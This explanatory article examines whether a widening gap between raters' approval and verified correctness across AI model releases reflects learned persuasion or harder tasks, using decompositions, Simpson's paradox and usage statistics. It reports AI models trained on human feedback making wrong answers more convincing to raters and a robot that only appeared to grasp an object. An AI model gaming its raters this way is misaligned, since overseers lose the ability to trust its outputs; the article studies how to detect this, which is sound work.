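# Rising task difficulty as a confound in approval–correctness gaps across model releases

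## What the approval–correctness gap is and what can move it

The approval–correctness gap is the difference between how often human raters judge an AI model's answers correct and how often those answers are correct. If the gap widens from one model release to the next, the newer model may have learned to persuade its raters, or it may have been tested on harder questions, which raters check less reliably. Task difficulty is then a confound because it changes along with the suspected cause and also affects the gap. A simple comparison of the two releases cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of difficulty.

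### Raters, verified answers and error rates

Raters are people who judge a model's answers for a developer or researcher, often under a time limit. In the factuality task of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters searched online and then labelled each sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

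A verified answer comes from a check that takes more time and resources. For QuALITY, the source of those reading questions, three to five people with no time limit determined the correct choice. For APPS, the source of the programming problems, a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's unit tests (short automatic checks of its output), which average 34 per problem. Both checks can be wrong, but they don't depend on how convincing the model's answer sounds.

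With raters' verdicts and verified answers for the same set of answers, a developer can count four shares:

- approval, the share of all answers that raters judge correct;
- correctness, written *c*, the share of all answers that are right according to the verified answers;
- the false approval rate, written *f*, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve (some papers call it the false positive rate);
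- the false rejection rate, written *m*, which is the share of right answers that raters reject.

The gap is approval minus correctness, in percentage points. The two error rates have different denominators. A false approval rate of 30% means that 30% of a model's wrong answers are approved. If the model is wrong one time in ten, 3% of all its answers are both wrong and approved.

Raters' verdicts are not always yes or no, so the gap also depends on how they are counted. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct and counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rater at exactly 50% counted as disapproving. Refusals also need a counting rule. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, sorted outputs into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and found that later models in several families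 avoided answering less often and gave wrong answers more often. Suppose a developer counts refusals as wrong answers that nobody approves. An older release refuses 20 questions out of 100, the newer one answers all 20 wrongly, and raters approve six of those answers. The gap widens by six points with no change in correctness. Excluding refusals does not solve the problem, because the two releases' percentages are then based on different sets of questions.

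### The gap identity

Approved answers are of two kinds. A share *c* of all answers is right, and raters approve all of these except the fraction *m*. The remaining share, 1 − *c*, is wrong, and raters approve the fraction *f* of it. Adding the two gives

approval = *c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*f*

and subtracting *c* gives

gap = (1 − *c*)*f* − *cm*.

False approvals raise the gap and false rejections lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for AI judges, treating human labels as the truth. The algebra is the same whoever judges, and it underlies Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction for estimates from imperfect tests, such as estimates of disease prevalence.

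The two kinds of mistake move approval in opposite directions, so they can cancel. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge who approves 30% of wrong answers (*f*) and rejects 10% of right ones (*m*). If 750 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge rejects 75 of those and approves 75 of the 250 wrong ones. Approval is then 75%, the same as correctness, so the gap is zero even though 150 of the verdicts are mistaken. In general, the mistakes cancel when correctness (*c*) equals *f*/(*f* + *m*). Approval overstates correctness below that level and understates it above.

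The gap can change only if at least one of the three quantities in the identity changes. It widens when *f* rises, when *c* falls or when *m* falls. A fall in *m* is harmless and easy to overlook. If the same judge came to reject only 2% of right answers, the gap on the same 1,000 answers would go from zero to six points, although the number of approved wrong answers had not changed.

A developer who knows both error rates can also use the identity to calculate correctness from approval alone, since *c* = (approval − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) limits the use of this formula across models to cases where the judge's error rates do not vary from one model to another. That is a large assumption to make across releases. Suppose a developer measures the 30% and 10% error rates on one release, and on the next release correctness stays at 75%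 while the false-approval rate rises to 50%. Approval rises to 80%, and the formula with the old rates gives a correctness of about 83%, so the model appears to have improved when only the checking has become worse. Learned persuasion would cause this error, and so would a set of tasks on which wrong answers are harder to spot.

### Why a widening gap causes concern

Much of the concern stems from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that raters score highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. The program used these choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns a score to behaviour, and then learned to behave in ways that scored well. After about 900 choices,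 which took the person less than an hour, the figure could do a backflip.

Language models are usually trained in a similar way. Raters judge outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to score highly with the reward model. Wen and colleagues separate three things that this procedure can confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time would approve it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but training optimizes for the reward model's score, which inherits the weaknesses of the raters' time-limited approval.

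OpenAI ran into the difficulty in the same 2017 project. A robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to the person watching to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. There are many more ways for an argument or a program to look right than for a robot hand, and there may be no equally simple cue to add. Wen and colleagues report that human-feedback training made wrong answers more convincing to their raters. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training set-up may explain much of the result.

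Training for approval can succeed by making more answers right, making right answers easier to recognise, or making wrong answers more convincing (raising *f*), and the approval score alone doesn't show which of these happened. Raising *f* raises approval more when the model is wrong more often. A ten-point rise in *f* adds one point of approval for a model that is right 90% of the time, but six points for a model that is right 40% of the time. The incentive to look right is therefore strongest on tasks the model mostly fails. This makes the confound worse than it first appears, because hard tasks could both widen the gap directly and strengthen the pressure towards persuasion during training.

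### Solving difficulty and checking difficulty

A task can be hard in two ways. Solving difficulty is how hard the task is to answer correctly, and checking difficulty is how hard it is for a given rater to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the identity, solving difficulty affects *c*, while checking difficulty affects *f* and *m*.

Solving a task can be much harder than checking an answer to it. Zhou and colleagues' test items include the anagram "elmtweoascnednkg", which scores about 97 on their 0-to-100 scale of expected human failure. Most people need a long search to find the word, but they can check a proposed answer, "acknowledgements", in a minute by crossing off the sixteen letters and confirming that the word exists. Longer anagrams would lower a model's correctness but leave careful raters almost as accurate as before.

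Another item from the same study is hard both to solve and to check. It asks which of four options gives the reagents that turn a particular carboxylic acid into an acyl azide and then into an amine, and people's expected failure rate is above 99.9. A rater who sees the model choose option C needs roughly as much chemistry to judge that answer as to choose it. An organic chemist might check it quickly, so checking difficulty depends on both the task and the rater. The participants whose expectations set the difficulty scale were mostly non-experts, and the scale measures how hard items are to solve, not to check.

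Computer science formalizes this distinction. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that the class of problems known as NP contains those whose solutions a computer can verify efficiently, whether or not anyone knows an efficient way to find them. Sudoku is the familiar example. Checking a solution can also be harder than producing one. It can be easy to write a short program that works on every input anyone tries, and much harder to establish that no input will break it.

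Much of the direct evidence on how closely the difficulty of checking a task follows the difficulty of solving it comes from studies that use AI models as the checkers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that tasks that were easier to solve were generally easier to check. But Sudoku, logic puzzles and school-level mathematics were easier to check than their solving difficulty suggested, whereas questions of specialised science or general knowledge took much the same knowledge to check as to solve. For search tasks, in which a model must find an obscure fact online, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that the advantage of checking over solving grew as the tasks became harder. AI checkers don't have a human rater's three-minute limit or gaps in knowledge,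 so these results are better evidence about the structure of the tasks than about how well people would check them. They still show that a fall in correctness does not prove that checking has become harder to the same degree.

If raters made no mistakes, *f* and *m* would both be zero, and so would the gap, however hard the tasks were to solve. Harder tasks can therefore widen the gap only if raters already make mistakes or if the added difficulty causes them to make more.

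### Rival explanations of a widening gap

When the gap is wider for a newer release, at least four explanations are open, and more than one can be true at once.

- The task mix, meaning the shares of easier and harder tasks in the set on which a release is judged, may have shifted towards harder tasks. The gap can then widen even if the model answers each kind of task no more persuasively than its predecessor did.
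- The surviving errors, the wrong answers that a stronger model still gives after its easier errors have gone, may be subtler. Raters then approve a larger share of the wrong answers because the obvious ones are no longer there to reject.
- Raters' habits may have changed, for instance because they have less time per answer or have come to trust the model. Such a change would raise the false approval rate even if the answers in front of the raters were the same as before.
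- The model may have acquired learned persuasion, a rise in raters' approval of wrong answers that results from training on their approval. It might argue more fluently for a wrong answer, or write a faulty program that passes the few tests a rater is likely to try.

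## How a harder mix of tasks widens the gap by arithmetic alone

The overall gap between approval and correctness is an average of the gaps on easy and hard tasks, weighted by each group's share of the tasks. If raters overrate answers to hard tasks more than answers to easy ones, increasing the share of hard tasks widens the overall gap.

The table below gives an invented example with two levels of difficulty. For both releases, raters approve 20% of wrong answers on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, and they reject 5% of right answers on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. The new release is right more often than the old one at both levels, but 60% of its tasks are hard, compared with 20% for the old release.

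| | Easy, old | Easy, new | Hard, old | Hard, new | All, old | All, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Correctness (*c*) | 80% | 95% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 62% |
| False approval rate (*f*) | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 38.7% | 57.9% |
| False rejection rate (*m*) | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Approval | 80% | 91.25% | 67.5% | 70% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
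| Gap (points) | 0 | −3.75 | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

On hard tasks, the old release is wrong 70% of the time, and raters approve 60% of those wrong answers, which adds 42 points to the gap. They also reject 15% of the 30% that are right, which subtracts 4.5 points and leaves a gap of 37.5. On easy tasks, these two rating errors cancel out, so the gap is zero. The old release's tasks are 80% easy and 20% hard, so its overall gap is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 7.5 points. The new release has a gap of −3.75 points on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones. Its tasks are 40% easy and 60% hard, so its overall gap is 0.4 × (−3.75) + 0.6 × 30 = 16.5 points.

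The overall false approval rate is also an average, weighted by each level's share of the wrong answers. Hard tasks supplied 47% of the old release's wrong answers and 95% of the new one's, so the overall rate rose from 38.7%, near the midpoint of 20% and 60%, to 57.9%. A developer who saw only the last two columns would have good reason to suspect persuasion, because correctness also fell by eight points while approval rose by one. The shares of wrong answers depend on which tasks the model gets right as well as on the task mix, so the overall rate can rise even when both releases answer the same items.

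### Simpson's paradox

The example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) distinguishes several varieties. In an association reversal, the trend within every group is the opposite of the overall trend, as when the gap narrows at both levels of difficulty but widens overall. In Yule's association paradox, a trend appears overall but not within any group, as with the false approval rate.

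*Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares China and Italy by case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases that ended in death. In early March 2020, Italy's rate was lower than China's in every age group but 2.2 percentage points higher overall. Most of Italy's confirmed cases were in people aged 60 and over, while most of China's were in people aged 30 to 59. Changing only the age distribution of China's cases to match Italy's would have raised China's overall rate by more than three percentage points.

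By late May the difference between the countries had grown to 11.4 points, but the part due to age had stayed between 3 and 3.5, so the age mix that explained the original difference could not explain its growth. From mid-March, Italy's rate was higher even after allowing for age, around the time the north's health system was reported to be close to collapse. Similarly, a developer who has traced one widening of the gap to harder tasks still has to check whether harder tasks explain the next one.

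Full reversals may be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a reversal at no more than about 3%, under particular assumptions about how the data arise. But a developer who improves a model while giving it harder tasks creates opposing changes, which random data need not contain. Opposing effects can also distort a comparison without reversing it. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' data, the effects of age mix and age-specific fatality worked in opposite directions in 64 of 132 comparisons between places.

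Whether a developer should remove the effect of the task mix depends on what they want to measure. Suppose users bring harder questions to the new release because it is more capable. The harder mix is then a consequence of the release, so a developer who wants to know how often the model misleads people should count the whole increase in answers that are both wrong and approved. In the example, these rise from 11.6% to 22% of all answers. To learn whether the model has become more persuasive, the developer has to compare the releases at the same mix.

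Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 illustrate the same distinction. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. After accounting for department, researchers found a small bias in favour of women. The overall difference was real, but it did not show that departments preferred men.

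### The Kitagawa decomposition

Demographers have a standard way to divide such a difference into its parts. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955 to separate differences in, for example, death rates from differences in the ages of two populations. For the approval–correctness gap, let *w* be the share of tasks at one level of difficulty and *g* the gap at that level. Write Δ for the new release's value minus the old one's, and use "mean" for the simple average of the two. Then, adding over all levels,

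change in gap = sum of (Δ*w* × mean *g*) + sum of (Δ*g* × mean *w*).

The sum containing Δ*w* is the composition effect, the part due to the task mix. The sum containing Δ*g* is the within-level effect, the part due to changes in the gap on tasks of the same difficulty. In the example they come to the following, in percentage points:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task mix | −0.4 × (−1.875) = +0.75 | 0.4 × 33.75 = +13.50 | +14.25 |
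| Within levels | −3.75 × 0.6 = −2.25 | −7.5 × 0.4 = −3.00 | −5.25 |
| Total | −1.50 | +10.50 | +9.00 |

The new release therefore did better on tasks of the same difficulty, even though the overall gap widened. To calculate this, a developer needs only the share of tasks and the gap at each difficulty level, not the individual verdicts.

Economists use a more general method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which compares groups by fitting a regression to each. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that Kitagawa's method is the special case in which the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is linear. Approval and correctness are both yes-or-no outcomes, so a developer can decompose each by difficulty level and subtract the results to decompose the gap.

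Kitagawa's use of averages avoids a remainder. Applying the change in mix to the old release's gaps gives a contribution of +15 points from the mix, and applying the changes in the gaps to the old release's mix gives −4.5 points from the gaps. The total is 10.5, 1.5 points more than the actual change, because the mix and the gaps changed together. Das Gupta's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives a similar example from American birth rates. With 1940 as the standard, the fall between 1940 and 1988 divides into 2.940 births per thousand people from changes in age- and sex-specific birth rates and 0.620 from changes in the population's age and sex structure. These add up to 0.024 more than the actual fall of 3.536. Using the average of the two years as the standard splits the discrepancy equally and gives 2.928 and 0.608.

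Some researchers keep the remainder as a separate interaction term, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does. Das Gupta defends the averages, arguing that there is no reason to make one population the standard. He also quotes Kitagawa's remark that "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent".

*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It does not do so in the invented example, where the within-level effect is −4.5 points with the old mix and −6 with the new one. But suppose a new release's gap were five points narrower on easy tasks and five points wider on hard ones. The within-level effect would then be −3 points with the old mix of 20% hard tasks and +1 with the new mix of 60%. Kitagawa's average would be −1, which would hide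 the wider gap on hard tasks. A developer should therefore report the gap at each level alongside the total.

Researchers who study why models perform worse on new data make a similar division. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the usual split between a change in the kinds of cases a model receives and a change in outcomes for cases of the same kind, then looks for subgroups in which either has made performance much worse. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds a separate term for cases that were rare or absent in the original data. Such cases are a problem for Kitagawa's formula, because if the old release faced no hard tasks, its gap on them is unknown. The developer would have to test the old release on some hard tasks before dividing the change.

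### When the gap widens, holds steady or narrows

With two levels of difficulty, a change in the task mix changes the overall gap by the rise in the share of hard tasks multiplied by the difference between the mean gaps on hard and easy tasks. A harder mix therefore widens the overall gap only if the gap is wider on hard tasks. Adding long anagrams, which are hard to solve but easy to check, would have little effect. If a model solved 30% of them, and raters rejected 2% of its correct answers and approved 2% of its wrong ones, a test made up entirely of anagrams would have a gap of 0.8 points.

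Better answers can also offset a harder mix. If the new release in the original example got 60% of hard tasks right instead of 40%, its gap on them would fall from 30 points to 15, and its overall gap would be 7.5 points, the same as the old release's. The task mix would still add 11.25 points, but improvement within difficulty levels would subtract 11.25. At 70% correct on hard tasks, the overall gap would narrow to 3 points. The overall gap widens only when improvement on hard tasks is too small to offset their larger share.

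An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so changing the mix alone could not raise the old release's overall gap above 37.5 points, its gap on hard tasks. If the new release had an overall gap of 40 points, its gap must be wider than the old release's on at least one difficulty level.

A harder mix can even hide persuasion if raters reject many more right answers on hard tasks, perhaps because they cannot follow a difficult argument. In the invented figures below, both releases have the same correctness and false rejection rate at each difficulty level, but raters approve the new release's wrong answers ten percentage points more often at both levels.

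| | Easy, old | Easy, new | Hard, old | Hard, new | All, old | All, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Correctness (*c*) | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% | 68% |
| False approval rate (*f*) | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 23.3% | 37.5% |
| False rejection rate (*m*) | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| Gap (points) | 0 | +2 | −12 | −8 | −2.4 | −4.0 |

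The overall gap falls by 1.6 points although raters have become easier to fool on every kind of task. Approval understates correctness on hard tasks, so a larger share of them lowers the overall gap. The change in task mix contributes −4.4 points, which more than offsets the +2.8 points from changes within difficulty levels. A developer who looked for persuasion only after the overall gap had widened would miss this case.

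Pooled figures have hidden real changes in a language model before. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but the results separated by context showed that fairness fell significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

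### Which part could be persuasion

The within-level effect still combines changes in the model's correctness with changes in raters' mistakes. Applying the same averaging to the gap identity separates them. At each level,

Δ*g* = (1 − mean *c*) × Δ*f* − (mean *f* + mean *m*) × Δ*c* − mean *c* × Δ*m*.

Only the Δ*f* term, the change in the false approval rate, could reflect learned persuasion. The Δ*c* term is the effect of the model getting more or fewer answers right, and the Δ*m* term is the effect of raters rejecting right answers more or less often. In the original example, neither error rate changed at either level, so the whole −5.25 points came from better answers.

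A developer needs this further split because better answers can hide the fact that raters have become easier to fool. Suppose raters approved 70% of the new release's wrong answers on hard tasks instead of 60%. The overall gap would then be 20.1 points, and the within-level effect would still be negative, at −2.85 points. That effect would combine −5.45 points from better answers with +2.6 points from the higher false approval rate.

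The 2.6 points also understate the effect of the extra false approvals, which raised the overall gap by 3.6 points, from 16.5 to 20.1. Much of the difference appears in the contribution of the task mix, which rises from 14.25 to 15.45 points because it uses the mean gap on hard tasks, and that gap is now wider. Part of the effect of persuasion can therefore be counted as an effect of task mix. Das Gupta warns that the effects in a decomposition need not be causal and may reflect hidden forces. The rise from 60% to 70% might come from learned persuasion, subtler surviving errors, or raters having less time to check.

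## Whether newer models are given harder tasks

Task difficulty can explain a widening gap only if newer releases face harder tasks. Whether they do depends on where the developer gets the answers it compares, which may be users' own conversations, prompts that paid raters write, public sites where visitors vote on answers, or a test set. Difficulty can rise in one of these sources while it falls in another.

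Detailed figures on the first source appear in the Economic Index, a series of reports from Anthropic on what people use its Claude models for.

### How Anthropic estimates difficulty

A Claude model labels a large sample of conversations, and three of the resulting estimates can serve as rough measures of how hard a task is to solve:

- schooling, the years of formal education that someone would need to understand the user's prompt;
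- human time, the time that a competent professional would need to do the task without AI;
- wage, the average hourly pay of US workers who do the task, which Anthropic finds by matching each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American occupations.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives averages of 12.2 years of schooling and 3.1 hours of human time for requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in November 2025. Requests for help with software averaged 13.8 years and 3.3 hours, while requests about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 years and 1.8 hours.

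The labels are approximate. Appel and colleagues checked most of the new ones against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts and kept those that were directionally accurate. They warn that Claude may underestimate schooling for many tasks. They also labelled conversations with a newer model than in the previous edition, and note that different models can produce somewhat different labels. A small change between editions could therefore come from the labelling.

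The level of schooling a task requires is only weakly related to whether Claude fails at it. By its own assessment of the transcripts, Claude succeeded on 70% of Claude.ai tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66% of college-level ones. The time a person would need for a task was a better predictor for requests sent through Anthropic's API, which lets other software call Claude. Success there fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more.

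Wages can also be a misleading measure of task difficulty. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) notes that pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as much text. A small fix to one function and the reworking of a whole program may both count as debugging in O*NET, so the wage measure would stay the same if users brought harder bugs to each new release.

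None of the three measures checking difficulty.

### Chat became slightly easier

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to give Claude harder tasks as it improved. The next edition allowed a first test of this expectation. The earlier sample came from a week in November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the later one from a week in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out.

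Anthropic (2026) found that the average Claude.ai task had become slightly easier on all three measures. Schooling fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, the average wage fell from $49.3 to $47.9 an hour, and human time fell by about two minutes. However, Claude judged the tasks slightly less feasible for a person working without AI.

Much of the change came from shifts in who used the service and what they used it for. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations as more casual users signed up. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API.

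A modest shift in the task mix is enough to produce a fall of this size. With the November averages, moving about six in every hundred conversations from software to everyday life would lower average schooling by 0.3 years, even if no software request became easier. The real shift involved many more kinds of task, but the same arithmetic applies.

If a developer had measured the approval–correctness gap on Claude.ai conversations from those two weeks and found that it had widened, these averages would not support the explanation that tasks had become harder. They wouldn't rule it out either, because an average can fall while the share of very hard tasks grows, if the share of very easy tasks grows enough to offset it. The developer would need to know the share of tasks at each level of difficulty, which the Kitagawa decomposition also requires.

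The average wage attached to tasks on the API rose, partly because coding work moved there from Claude.ai. Much of it came through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, which splits a job into many smaller calls. Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so the higher average wage does not mean that a single API answer would have been harder for a rater to judge.

### The strongest models attract harder tasks

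Users send more demanding work to stronger models when they have a choice. In the March edition, Anthropic compared the use of Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, across occupations. Opus's share of conversations rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API for every additional $10 in a task's hourly wage.

Paying Claude.ai customers used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that technical users may notice that Opus performs better, that other users may save it for difficult work to avoid reaching their usage limits, and that the cheaper Sonnet models may already be good enough for most educational tasks.

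These figures compare classes of model that were available at the same time, so they do not show that each new release gets harder tasks than the last. They do show how a comparison between releases could mislead. If the old release stays available and users move only their hardest work to the new one, the old release's tasks become easier on average and the new release's tasks are harder than average, even though users as a group are asking for the same things as before.

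Opus's share of use also varies by product. In the June edition, Anthropic reports that Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, a product for longer-running tasks. A developer who compared all of Opus's traffic with all of Sonnet's would largely be comparing programming with chat.

People's requests also vary with how long they have used Claude. In the March edition, prompts needed almost one more year of schooling for every year since the user had signed up, and longer-standing users had more successful conversations, even on similar tasks. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. These differences don't establish that individuals bring harder prompts over time, because early adopters may have had technical work from the start, and people who found Claude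 unhelpful may have left.

When a sample is taken can affect how hard its tasks are. If experienced users try a new release first, its early tasks will be harder than its later ones. The day of the week also matters. In the June edition, personal use of chat and Cowork rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That increase is about twice as large as the change in personal use between November and February.

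### Coding sessions became more demanding

The clearest signs of rising difficulty come from Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff and estimated the complexity of each on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (expert work that would take a person weeks or months). The average rose from 3.2 in February 2025 to 3.8 in August. Typical tasks were troubleshooting a Python module import error at 3.2 and building and optimizing a caching system at 3.8.

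Over the same six months, new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of transcripts, and design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Claude's longest run of actions without human input grew from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, while human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Anthropic's engineers are an unusual group because they have early access to the company's tools and a stake in their success. The company cautions that the changes may partly reflect how teams adopted Claude Code. Because it sampled transcripts in proportion to use, it can tell that complex work made up a larger share, but not how much the total amount of complex work grew.

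A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers a broader group of around 235,000 people, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A model estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the shares spent operating software, analyzing data and writing grew.

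Tasks of the same kind also became more valuable, so the changing mix of work does not explain the whole increase. The estimated value of tasks rose by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it. The overall average rose by less than any of these, so other kinds of work must have gained less or the mix must have shifted towards lower-value work.

Price is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a long, routine job can cost more than a short, difficult one. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. It also points out that the sessions can be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. Anyone who tried to measure the approval–correctness gap on this kind of work would face the same problem.

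### Users choose what they bring

Rising difficulty can be hard to see in a model's success rate, because users adjust their tasks to what the model can do. Appel and colleagues compared their figures with those of METR, a nonprofit research organization that tests different models on the same tasks. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. The equivalent figure was 3.5 hours in the API traffic, which mostly came from the same model, and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, though the Claude.ai figure was extrapolated from a straight line fitted to the data.

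Conversation accounts for some of the difference, because a Claude.ai user can break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Users also choose what to ask, and if they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, its success rate will overstate how well it would do on everything they might have asked.

A better model may not have a higher success rate in real traffic if users give it harder tasks. Suppose an old release succeeds on 70% of two-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, and a new one succeeds on 80% and 65%. If three-quarters of the old release's tasks take two hours and the rest take four, its overall success rate is 65%. If those proportions are reversed for the new release, its overall rate is about 69%. The new release is 10 to 15 points better on tasks of the same length, but less than four points better overall.

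Users also choose tasks by how easily they can check the result. In interviews for the 2025 staff study, Anthropic's engineers said they tended to delegate work they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness". When people choose this way, tasks can get harder to solve without getting much harder to check, so the harder tasks should add little to the approval–correctness gap.

But engineers in the same study also used Claude for work outside their specialities. A backend engineer described using it to build a complex user interface that he could not have built himself. Such a task may be no harder than his usual work, but he is less able to spot mistakes in the result.

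### Prompts from paid raters and public arenas

Paid raters often write the prompts and judge the answers, so a developer can make the prompts harder on purpose. Meta did this with Llama 2, an earlier family of its models. It asked annotators to start with relatively simple prompts, then move on in later rounds to more complex ones and to prompts that would teach the model new skills (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

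Instructions to raters can also make tasks harder, even if nobody plans to raise difficulty. Suppose a developer asks raters to write prompts that the current release gets wrong half the time. Correctness will then be about 50% for every release, however much the model improves, because the raters have to find harder prompts each time. With correctness fixed, the gap can change only through the rates of false approval and false rejection. False approvals may rise because wrong answers to harder prompts are more difficult to recognise, so an increase isn't clear evidence of persuasion.

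A change of raters can offset the effect of harder prompts. If the developer hires chemists to write the harder chemistry prompts and also to judge the answers, checking may not become less reliable. To interpret a change in the gap, the developer needs a record of the prompts, the instructions and the raters' expertise in each round.

Public preference arenas are websites where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Visitors choose the prompts, so difficulty could drift in either direction. Specialists might come to test a new model on hard problems, or publicity might bring in casual visitors with easy ones. Anthropic's figures are a poor basis for guessing what happened in an arena, because difficulty in its traffic moved in opposite directions for coding and chat.

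An arena's operator could test whether prompts are getting harder by having one model rate the difficulty of prompts from successive months, in random order and without their dates. Using the same model throughout would avoid mistaking a change in the rater for a change in the prompts. To calculate the approval–correctness gap, the operator would also need verified answers and a separate judgement of whether each response was correct, because a visitor can prefer one of two wrong responses.

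When both models answer the same prompt, a drift in difficulty affects them equally. It becomes a confound when someone compares votes from different months, or two models that faced different opponents and prompts.

### Replacing saturated test items

A test item is saturated when nearly every current model answers it correctly, so it no longer helps distinguish between them. Evaluators then replace it with a harder one. Models overtook non-expert people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, little more than a year after its release. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of harder tasks in the same style.

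Replacing saturated items keeps a test useful for ranking new models, but it means that new results come from a harder test than old ones. In an invented example, 60% of a test's items are saturated. The current release answers 98% of these correctly, and raters approve 20% of its wrong answers and reject 2% of its right ones. On the remaining items it is right half the time, and raters approve 50% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its right ones. Approval is 1.6 points below correctness on the saturated items and 20 points above it on the others, for an overall gap of about 7 points.

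If the evaluator replaces all the saturated items with ones as hard as the rest, the gap rises to 20 points for the same release and the same raters. A new release that got 60% of these items right would have a gap of 14 points. The new release does better than the old one on the harder items, but its gap looks like a deterioration when compared with the old release's published 7 points.

The way evaluators choose replacement items can distort the comparison further. Evaluators often write many candidates and keep those that a current model fails, but some of those failures will be due to chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 candidates correctly, it will fail about 50 on the first attempt and get about 25 of those 50 right on a second. Its correctness on the kept items appears to have risen from zero to 50% though the model hasn't changed, so the evaluator has to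 run the old release again instead of reusing the results used to select the items.

Newer models are almost certainly given harder tasks where an evaluator has replaced saturated items or a developer has told raters to write harder prompts. In user traffic, difficulty appears to have risen in Claude Code and fallen slightly on Claude.ai. To attribute a wider gap to harder tasks, a developer has to measure the change in difficulty in the set of answers that produced the gap, including both how hard the tasks are to solve and how hard the answers are to check.

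## Why raters check answers to harder tasks less reliably

Raters may approve more wrong answers on harder tasks because they are less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, or because they lean towards approval when they are unsure. These two effects can move the approval–correctness gap in opposite directions. Signal detection theory gives a way to measure each one separately.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

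The theory treats a rater's impression of an answer as a number that rises with how correct the answer looks. Right answers look more correct on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers look more correct than some right ones. The rater approves every answer whose number is above a cut-off.

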